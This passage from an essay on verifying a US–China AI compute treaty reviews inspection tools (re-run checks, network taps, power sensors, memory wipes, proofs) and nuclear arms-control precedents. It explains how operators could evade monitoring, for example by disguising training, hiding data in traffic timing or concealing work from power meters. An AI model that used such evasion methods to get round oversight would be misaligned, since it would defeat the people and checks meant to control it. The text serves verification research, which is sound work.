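Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with up to 30 billion weights, using A100 and H200 chips. Honest runs matched the inspector's on more than 98 percent of tokens. When a company secretly substituted a version of the model compressed to 4-bit numbers, DiFR distinguished it from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A subtler change, which compressed only the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it, because the inspector can process the finished answer all at once.

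The basic method missed the smallest changes to the largest model when it had to allow for normal differences between A100s and H200s. It caught them when the inspector used the same type of chip and software as the company. A trusted cluster would therefore probably need Huawei chips to check work done on Huawei chips.

DiFR can show that a company's answers came from the model it declared, but it doesn't check training. It might help with reinforcement learning, because the model's attempts are ordinary output that an inspector could test in the same way.

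### Tapping the network

Re-runs cover only declared work. Network taps could reveal some of the rest by copying the data that passes through a cable. On an optical fibre, the tap can be a passive splitter that diverts part of the light. A device behind the splitter timestamps and hashes each piece of data. The operator keeps the data, and inspectors later pick some of the hashes and ask for the matching data.

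Network taps are cheapest where the data centre connects to the outside world. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the parts for these taps at a site with 200,000 chips would cost about $885,000, even if traffic were 100 times heavier than expected. That is around 0.01 percent of what such a site costs to build. Stock exchanges already use similar devices to keep exact records of trading.

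The taps would also have to stop operators from hiding messages in ordinary traffic, for example in its timing. The *Fingerprinting* design includes a gateway that removes most opportunities to do this. Cankaya estimates that roughly 100 bits per second might still get through, and calls this the most important unknown. At that rate, it would take about 250 years to send out a 100-gigabyte model, but an operator could send about a megabyte a day, as much text as a long novel. A tap at the edge of the data centre could therefore stop a secret model from being sent out, but not the results of research that the model did inside.

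Taps between the chips would give inspectors a better view of the work itself, at an estimated 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the cost of the data centre. Inspectors would have to sample the traffic because there is too much to record in full. They would also miss some traffic entirely, because chips in the same rack often communicate over copper wires, which passive splitters can't tap. Google connects more than 9,000 of its chips in a single group, and a whole frontier training run could take place inside one group without any of its traffic passing through a tap between groups.

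All these costs are estimates. The device in the *Fingerprinting* paper is also only a design, though according to the paper a small team of engineers could probably build a demonstration version in a few months.

### Measuring power

#### What kind of work a chip is doing

Power sensors have produced the most results so far. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes 930 five-second recordings made with a sensor clamped around the power cables of one H200. The recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A program trained on them distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models absent from the recordings it was trained on. Training was recognisable mainly by the brief moment when the chip updates the model's weights.

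Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways, and tested the program on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth, a light form of training mixed with ordinary inference, only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule for detecting the weight update raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent compared with ordinary training of the whole model.

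A detector of this kind has to be trained to recognise forbidden work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) took the opposite approach, again on one H200, by training a detector only on recordings of permitted work and having it raise an alarm at anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, usually about three seconds after they began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was active for only half an hour of that time.

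Kimpson also found several ways in which the detector fails:

- When the recordings left out one kind of permitted work, the alarm was on almost constantly while the chip did that work. This is a nuisance, but inspectors would notice it.
- When the recordings were incomplete in a different way, or contained some training, the detector missed hidden training and raised no false alarms. Inspectors would have no sign that anything was wrong.
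- Recordings made on a single day were a poor guide to other days. A detector based on one day's inference flagged 29 percent of the inference on other days.

Silent failure is the most worrying of these for a treaty, because the operator runs the chip while inspectors make the recordings. Inspectors would have to watch closely while they record. They could also run known training from time to time to check that the detector flags it, though a detector that catches obvious training can still miss disguised training.

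Kimpson also tried Gargiulo and Kulp's published detectors on the new recordings. The detector trained on disguises caught every training run that shared the chip with inference, but it also labelled all the permitted prompt-reading work as training. The detector trained without disguises rarely made that mistake but completely missed one of the hidden runs. So a detector that works well in one laboratory can do badly on somebody else's workload, even on the same type of chip.

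#### How much work it is doing

Power is a much weaker guide to the amount of computing, because some operations use more energy than others. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculated how much hidden work an electricity meter could miss. On an A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending on the format of the numbers and their values.

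Even if inspectors know that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, each operation could cost anything from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. They have to allow for the higher figure. If the real cost is at the lower end, the operator can spend the difference on hidden work, which might cost as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation. In the worst case, declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's capacity, and uncertainty about its idle power adds another 0.26 to the total:

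0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16.

So the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work may use a faster number format. It is also a pessimistic figure, since the 0.51 comes from multiplying zeros, which does no useful work. But Kimpson and colleagues also built real cheating runs that used no more energy than honest ones, and the largest hid work equal to 41 percent of capacity.

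Inspectors can do better if they know more, as the table shows. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What inspectors know or assume | Most work that could stay hidden |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it on similar chips | 34% |
| Any hidden work resembles the layers of a real language model | 7% |
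| The chip was in use throughout, so its idle power is less uncertain | 6% |

The fall to 34 percent requires inspectors to know the chip's clock speed, which they have no deployable way to measure. If they don't know it, re-running the work hardly helps. The last two rows depend on assumptions about the cheat. Power measurement therefore looks more useful for spotting suspicious work than for enforcing a limit on FLOP.

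#### One meter for a whole building

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether one meter could cover a whole site, which would take much less equipment than a sensor on every chip. Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which gives the site's power use a rhythm. In simulations, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

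The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, disguised training also needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to produce an equally good model. A country that had to double or triple its computing to stay hidden would lose much of the benefit of cheating.

These results come from simulated power data. The meter detects a rhythm in power use, so other work with a similar cycle would also set it off.

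### Wiping memory

A chip might keep a secret model in its memory while it runs the declared one. Inspectors could rule this out by filling the memory with random data and checking that the chip can return it. Random data can't be compressed, so a chip that returns it all correctly has no room left for anything else. If an H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory, returned 140 gigabytes correctly, at most one gigabyte of old data could have survived, provided the chip could not store data elsewhere.

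Amodo is working on memory wipes and says some verification schemes would need proof of secure erasure, but its article gives no measurements. Nvidia's chips can already wipe memory in their confidential-computing mode, where a separate security processor overwrites it in response to signed commands, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). This protects customers from one another, but an inspector who relied on it would have to trust both the security processor and the company that made it.

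### Signed statements and mathematical proofs

Attestation would make much of this equipment unnecessary, because the chip would produce a signed report of what it was running. But the operator has the chip, and Shavit notes that security engineers generally expect someone with unlimited physical access to be able to defeat these features. The protocol therefore has inspectors examine chips for damage, because most physical attacks leave marks that are hard to hide.

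Trusting the chip's supplier is also a problem. Baker and colleagues say that before two hostile governments could rely on attestation, engineers would need a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design, and chipmakers would have to adopt security features that outsiders have thoroughly vetted.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly, without revealing the data or the weights, so inspectors do not have to trust the chip. But the method is slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion weights. A 2,000-token answer takes 2,000 steps, so proving it would take more than 18 days. The method would have to become thousands of times faster for routine use, although inspectors might use it for a few especially sensitive checks. It may also have a deeper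 weakness, because Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that a "hollow" model can pass such proofs with little computation.

### Proving one claim and nothing else

A company doesn't have to show inspectors its model to prove something about it. Suppose it claims that the model it is running is the one that passed the treaty's safety tests. It could prove this with a combination of the methods above:

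1. When the model passes the tests, inspectors record a hash of its weights.
2. While the model is in use, taps at the edge of the data centre record hashes of the questions and answers.
3. Inspectors choose some of these hashes at random.
4. The company loads the matching questions and answers, together with the model, into a trusted cluster that has no other connection to the outside.
5. The cluster confirms that everything matches the recorded hashes, re-runs the questions and uses DiFR to compare the answers.
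6. It releases a single result, pass or fail.

Inspectors leave with some hashes and a yes-or-no result. The company can't swap in a different model afterwards, because the new model's hash would not match. The result covers only traffic that went through the taps, so inspectors would still need other evidence that the chips weren't doing something else.

Another narrow claim that Amodo suggests is that a training run is following agreed code and data.

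### Why neither side would trust the other's device

China would worry that American-built taps in its data centres were copying model weights to Washington, while the United States would worry that Chinese-built taps there were ignoring certain traffic. Taking the devices apart might not resolve these worries. The *Fingerprinting* paper cites a survey of chip inspection methods, which concludes that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. Someone could alter a chip during design, manufacture or packaging, and software updates can't repair the change.

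The *Fingerprinting* design therefore needs no processor that both sides have to trust. The inspectors supply the device that computes the hashes. A passive splitter on its outgoing cable gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends. The operator has the original data, so it can compute the same hashes and compare them, and it would see anything extra that the device sent. The gateway also needs random numbers, and whoever chose them could use them to hide a message, so the two sides generate them together in a kind of electronic coin toss.

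This seems more practical than designing a chip that both governments would accept. The two sides would have to trust a splitter and the wiring, which are much easier to examine than a processor with billions of transistors. They would also have to guard the building, because one unmonitored cable would defeat the arrangement.

### Two pilots on real hardware

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s. The pilot should show whether the recorded traffic and the re-run answers agree in practice, which nobody can learn by testing the parts separately. Amodo also hosts the H200 that Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson used for their power trials.

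Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. The site's most valuable feature is a government-funded team whose job is to defeat the equipment. The team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. This makes the test stronger than the power trials, in which the disguises did not adapt to the detector. Amodo's article describes how both pilots work but reports no results from either, so the clearest negative findings still come from the power trials.

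### From one chip to a country

Kimpson's false-alarm rate of one every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but in a data centre with 100,000 chips it would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because a frontier training run would set off thousands of sensors together. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, only about 30 would be on at any moment. But this works only if the false alarms are independent, and a software update that changed how permitted work drew power could set off every sensor at once.

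Permitted work in a commercial data centre would also be much more varied than in Kimpson's trial, which used three kinds of permitted activity and one model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. A commercial data centre runs many models for many customers and changes them often, and the detector would need recordings of each one. Kimpson did not test how quickly the recording work would grow as models were added.

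Amodo's pilot used a single rack. At 32 chips per rack, enough H100s to match China's estimated stock would fill more than 60,000 racks. Someone would have to manufacture the verification devices, install them without disrupting the data centres' work, and protect them from tampering for years.

The number of inspectors is less of an obstacle. Shavit considered a world with ten million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100. To have a 90 percent chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in that world within 30 days, inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector could examine 1,000 a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But the calculation assumes that every chip keeps the hashed records that the protocol requires, and the chips now in use were not built to do so.

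The field also has few researchers. About 40 people attended a workshop on AI treaty verification in Berkeley, which Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* calls the first of its kind. The attendees agreed on the outline of a basic system that would not rely on either side's chips, but concluded that the field was short of people and money. They also found essentially no equivalent community in mainland China. That could delay a treaty as much as any technical problem, because China would need its own experts to examine the devices.

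## What arms control shows about verified limits

No government has verified a limit on AI, but governments have been limiting each other's weapons by treaty for more than a century. A few of those treaties, each chosen because it tests a different part of the problem, can show that an arrangement is possible or how one failed. They can't give the odds that an AI treaty would work, because they leave out the deals that rivals never reached and most of them involve the United States and the Soviet Union.

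### A ceiling of 150 kilotons

The closest precedent for a capability ceiling is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. It let the United States and the Soviet Union keep testing nuclear weapons underground but limited each explosion to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

Roland Timerbaev (2007), in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that he and the other negotiators finished the text in about three weeks, leaving a blank for the yield limit. Soviet agencies had first wanted a quota of one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on for smaller yields. The Soviet delegation dropped the idea, partly because such a complex limit would have needed stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept.

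Accounts differ on how the leaders arrived at the 150-kiloton limit. An American official told Timerbaev that the US military had wanted 600 kilotons, that the two foreign ministers settled on 200, and that President Nixon then talked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, down to 150. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) write instead that Nixon proposed 100 and the Americans raised it to 150 overnight because the defense secretary insisted. In both accounts, politics and military needs decided the number. The instruments only had to be good enough across the range under discussion, and van der Vink and Paine write that foreign seismic stations could readily monitor a limit of 75, 100 or 150 kilotons.

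The treaty did not take effect until 1976. In the meantime, the United States tested new warheads at about two to seven times the limit and assumed the Soviet Union was doing the same. An AI treaty that announced a ceiling two years before it took effect would give developers a similar reason to rush through their largest training runs.

The 150-kiloton limit on weapons tests left another loophole. The Soviet Union also used nuclear explosions for engineering, such as digging canals and storage caverns, and could have passed off weapons tests as engineering. The United States and the Soviet Union spent a year and a half negotiating a companion treaty that applied the same limit to these explosions, much longer than they had spent on the original treaty. The companion treaty allowed foreign observers at the largest group explosions but kept them away from the nuclear devices. Commercial training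 would pose the same problem for an AI ceiling, because it uses the same chips and methods as a military project.

### When measurement error looks like cheating

Each side planned to measure the other's tests from abroad with seismometers. Finding such large explosions was easy, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), and the challenge was to estimate their size. Seismologists used a formula of this kind:

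M = A + B log₁₀ q + b

Here M is the seismic magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, A and B are constants from past tests, and b corrects for the rock under the test site. If analysts leave out b, their yield estimate is wrong by a factor of 10^(b/B).

The American constants came mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The colder rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, carries the waves better, so a Soviet test looked bigger than an American test of the same size. The problem was already known. In 1965 the Nevada formula had given 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska.

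The US Air Force began reporting Soviet violations as soon as the limit took effect. In 1977 its scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed a correction but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests could appear to exceed the limit, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit, and the study concluded that the Soviet Union was complying. Van der Vink directed that study, and he and Paine favoured a complete test ban, so the two accounts are not independent. But Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons,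 reached the same conclusion. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, instead judged remote seismology too inaccurate for effective verification.

Some of that disagreement came from confusing measurement error with room to cheat. The official uncertainty was a factor of two, which means 95 percent of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense officials told Congress that the Soviet Union could therefore test at 300 kilotons and appear to comply. But the Soviet Union could not control the direction of the error, and a 300-kiloton test had only a one in 40 chance of reading 150 kilotons or less, the same as its chance of reading 600 kilotons or more.

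The table shows what happens if inspectors treat only readings above 300 kilotons as suspicious, assuming that errors are random and independent.

| True yield of each test | Chance that one test reads above 300 | Chance that at least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 150 kilotons (legal) | 2.5% | 22% |
| 200 kilotons | 13% | 74% |
| 300 kilotons | 50% | 99.9% |

Many high readings are stronger evidence of cheating than one, because even an honest country that tests at the limit will eventually produce one high reading, and a cheat that tests often will produce many. Combining independent methods also reduces error. Van der Vink and Paine's formula gives a combined accuracy of a factor of 1.6 for two methods that are each accurate to a factor of two, and a factor of 1.5 for three. Collecting more readings or combining methods does not remove an error that affects every reading, such as a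 wrong correction for the local rock. Inspectors need a few explosions of known size at the same site to correct that kind of error.

Under the treaty, each country would give the other the yields of two past tests in each distinct area of its test sites, but only once both had ratified it. The Senate delayed approval partly because it doubted the measurements of yield, and the data that would have improved them did not arrive until June 1988.

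### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union broke the deadlock by letting each side measure the other's nuclear explosions at the test site. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. On 17 August 1988 a Soviet team took measurements at an American test in Nevada, and a month later an American team did the same at a Soviet test in Kazakhstan.

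The American method, CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and how fast the cable shortened gave the yield to within about 30 percent. On the Nevada test, CORRTEX measured 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that remote seismometers, which American officials had dismissed as unreliable, measured 140. The US government insisted that the test was legal, and it probably was, since the readings exceeded the limit by much less than CORRTEX's margin of error.

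The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismometers, once calibrated for the Soviet site, could do about as well as the new instrument, CORRTEX, so greater accuracy did not settle the matter. CORRTEX also needed foreign staff at every test and could not detect a secret one. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that opponents of a total test ban saw these limitations as virtues, because work on CORRTEX took time away from work on a ban. A government that did not want an AI ceiling could use the same tactic by insisting on whichever instrument would take longest to build.

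The experiment's participants valued the contact more than the data. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. Private scientists had started earlier, in 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. Thomas Cochran of the council and the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov led this kind of work, according to Hughes's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran*.

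A new protocol gave each side the right to measure the other's larger tests on site and to use seismic stations inside the other's territory. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and it entered into force that December. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last test, on 24 October, so the United States never used the protocol to check a Soviet test.

The limit had held for 14 years without it, through about 220 American and 278 Soviet explosions. That is encouraging, but the limit was easy to keep. Both countries already had the data they needed from larger tests, and more accurate missiles had reduced the need for very powerful warheads. An AI ceiling would restrict something both countries still badly want.

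### Writing a limit that instruments can measure

The treaty's negotiators expected errors, so an understanding between the two sides allowed for one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year. Officials called this the "whoops" clause. An AI treaty would need something similar, with a stated margin of error and a rule for telling an accidental breach from a pattern of breaches. Otherwise, one side could accuse the other of cheating over the first odd reading from a power meter.

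Calibration should also begin before ratification. The power meters in the engineering trials need it for much the same reason the seismometers did. Each country could run a training job of known size while the other tested its own instruments. Unlike rock, chips change every year or two, so the countries would have to recalibrate for each new generation.

The Office of Technology Assessment also suggested how to lower a limit safely. The superpowers could first ban tests above 10 kilotons, which existing methods could monitor well, but install a network that could monitor tests down to one or two kilotons. They would lower the limit once they had seen how the network performed. For AI, that would mean starting with a cap high enough to enforce with a rough chip count, such as 10²⁷ FLOP, while installing the equipment that a lower cap would need. But better training methods might require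 a lower cap before the equipment was ready.

*Seismic verification of underground explosions*, a Livermore paper, called a verifiable total ban on nuclear tests "a contradiction in terms", because no instrument can rule out a very small explosion. The Office of Technology Assessment replied, in effect, that a ban could still be worthwhile if small secret tests did not matter much. Small secret training runs don't matter much today either, but they could if training methods improve.

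### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991. They also stationed inspectors outside one missile factory in each country for 13 years.

The American inspectors went to Votkinsk, in Russia, because the factory there made a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, but with a first stage closely resembling that of a banned missile. They watched the gates, measured anything large enough to contain a banned missile, and used X-ray equipment to check inside sealed canisters. They didn't need to see how workers built the missiles.

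Inspectors could count AI chips leaving a factory as they counted missiles leaving Votkinsk, but the job would be harder. At Votkinsk they could ignore any vehicle too small to carry a missile, whereas a suitcase can hold dozens of AI chips. Chip inspectors would therefore have to compare what left the factory with the silicon wafers and memory that went in.

The treaty broke down after its resident inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. Inspectors at Votkinsk might have missed the missile even if they had stayed, because they watched only one factory.

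### Checking a warhead without learning its design

The missile treaty avoided exposing the most sensitive secrets by counting missiles and letting each side remove the warheads first. Under a treaty that limited warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that an object was a real warhead without learning how it worked. In 1989, Cochran and Velikhov's teams held a gamma-ray detector to a missile tube on a Soviet cruiser and confirmed that there was a warhead inside, but the same radiation readings can also reveal details of a warhead's materials and how it works.

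One remedy is an information barrier, a computer that analyses the readings and shows inspectors only a green or red light. But each side then has to trust the computer, and AI inspectors have the same difficulty with a rival's chips.

In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to check that a warhead is genuine without measuring its secret design. Inspectors would send neutrons through the warhead and count how many came out at each point. Suppose a genuine warhead lets through 300 at one point and 700 at another. Before the test, the owner secretly loads the detectors at those points with counts of 700 and 300. A genuine warhead then brings both totals to 1,000, and the inspectors see only the totals. A fake that let through 450 at the first point would give 1,150 there.

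A warhead's owner could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two supposedly identical sets of detectors. The inspectors choose at random which set to use on the suspect object and which to use on a warhead they already accept as genuine. If the sets differ, the inspectors have an even chance of exposing the fraud in each round, and about a 97 percent chance over five rounds. Researchers have demonstrated the idea on metal cubes, but no treaty has used it.

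In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) wants AI inspections to have the same property, which he calls filterability, meaning that the inspected country can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Without it, he expects a vicious circle in which a country restricts access because it fears spying, the restrictions leave doubts, and opponents of the treaty use those doubts to demand more access. The seismic dispute shows that such demands can continue for a long time.

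AI is easier to verify than warheads in one respect, because a hash can show that two copies of a model are identical, and inspectors need no physical reference object that both sides accept as genuine. But Daley points out that a rival could combine reports that look harmless on their own with satellite images and hiring data, and might work out when a company was about to finish its next model.

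### Two treaties without inspectors

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy by tonnage. These limits largely worked for more than a decade without inspectors, but the treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed to build those instead. A cap on pre-training alone would similarly leave AI developers free to scale up reinforcement learning.

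Japan announced in December 1934 that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, which stopped binding it two years later. It then built the largest battleships in history. Inspectors could not have prevented this, because Japan left openly. Once the limits ended, the outcome depended on how quickly each country could build.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but had no system for verifying compliance, and the Soviet Union secretly went on to build one of the largest biological weapons programmes ever. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

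Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention and failed. Part of the reason, according to Daley, is that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may be full of commercial secrets. Disputes over export controls and defensive research also contributed to the failure. A large AI data centre is easier to find than a fermenter, but once inspectors are inside, permitted and forbidden research can be just as hard to tell apart.

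### Should Washington sign nothing?

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, draws on those two failures to argue that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign no binding limit. When compliance is hard to check and cheating is easy, it argues, a treaty restrains only the country that obeys it. Japan exploited the naval treaty by leaving it, while the Soviet Union stayed in the biological one and cheated. The institute thinks both problems would be worse with AI. It writes that "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain," since a model's parameter count is a poor measure of its ability, and that an illegal research programme looks just like a legal one.

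The institute would limit the talks to shared concerns, crisis channels and military AI, and it cites the Cold War hotline as its model. The hotline is an awkward example for a policy of signing nothing, because the United States and the Soviet Union set it up through a signed agreement in 1963, though that agreement didn't limit either side's weapons.

Neither of the institute's examples had inspectors, so they are evidence against limits that nobody can check. They provide little evidence about limits that instruments can measure, and the 150-kiloton ceiling is a counterexample the institute does not discuss. The losses from the two treaties also look smaller given that the American navy spent the early 1930s below its treaty allowance, because Congress would not pay for more ships, and that the United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention.

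Computing power is the nearest AI equivalent to tonnage. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers it necessary for frontier models and possible to control through hardware. It is an imperfect measure of capability, as tonnage was for navies. Some other AI limits fit the institute's description. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, and nobody has a good way to detect banned research by a few people with laptops.

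Talking without signing also has a drawback if the danger is growing. The Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, argues that AI control research most lacks time, and that the two governments could help create it. Talks will not create that time unless somebody slows down. The institute's advice is therefore sound for a ceiling signed today, before the instruments exist, but much weaker for a treaty that takes effect only after both sides have tested the instruments and that includes a right to leave and an agreed response to cheating.

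### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

Unlike nuclear weapons, most frontier AI belongs to private companies, but that alone doesn't rule out inspections. The American factory that Soviet inspectors watched under the missile treaty was privately owned, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have visited commercial chemical plants since 1997. But a chemical plant makes only a few products, whereas a data centre may run work for thousands of customers who never agreed to an inspection.

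A more serious difference is that anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them. The superpowers could eliminate a missile by cutting it up, but a country that deletes a forbidden model in front of inspectors may still have another copy. Daley notes that detecting a forbidden run after someone has copied the model gives "information, not a warning". A test ban could rely on seismologists measuring each explosion after it happened, but AI inspectors would have to detect a breach while training was still going on.

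AI also changes much faster than nuclear testing did. The United States and the Soviet Union took three years to go from agreeing on a joint experiment to having a treaty in force. In that time, better training methods could make a fixed compute cap far too loose. Scientists were able to spend two decades developing and testing ideas for monitoring a complete test ban because the physics of an explosion stayed the same.

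Some nuclear treaties rested on both sides accepting that neither could win a war. Daley warns that AI may offer no such basis for restraint if a country expects to gain a lasting monopoly by developing advanced AI first. He therefore thinks the nuclear record is more useful for its verification methods than for its strategy. Seismometers were good enough for verification years before the Senate accepted them, and what changed in the meantime was largely the relationship between Washington and Moscow. This qualifies Amodo's claim that verification technology made nuclear cooperation possible.

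China has never signed a treaty with the United States that limits either side's weapons. The two governments have little to build on beyond their 2024 statement on nuclear command, and their inspectors have not worked together as Soviet and American inspectors did. But China has some experience of verified limits. It accepts international inspections of its chemical industry, and in 1997 it agreed with Russia and three Central Asian states to limit troops near their borders, with inspections to check compliance. A joint test of instruments on one declared training job at one data centre would require less of China than either of those commitments.
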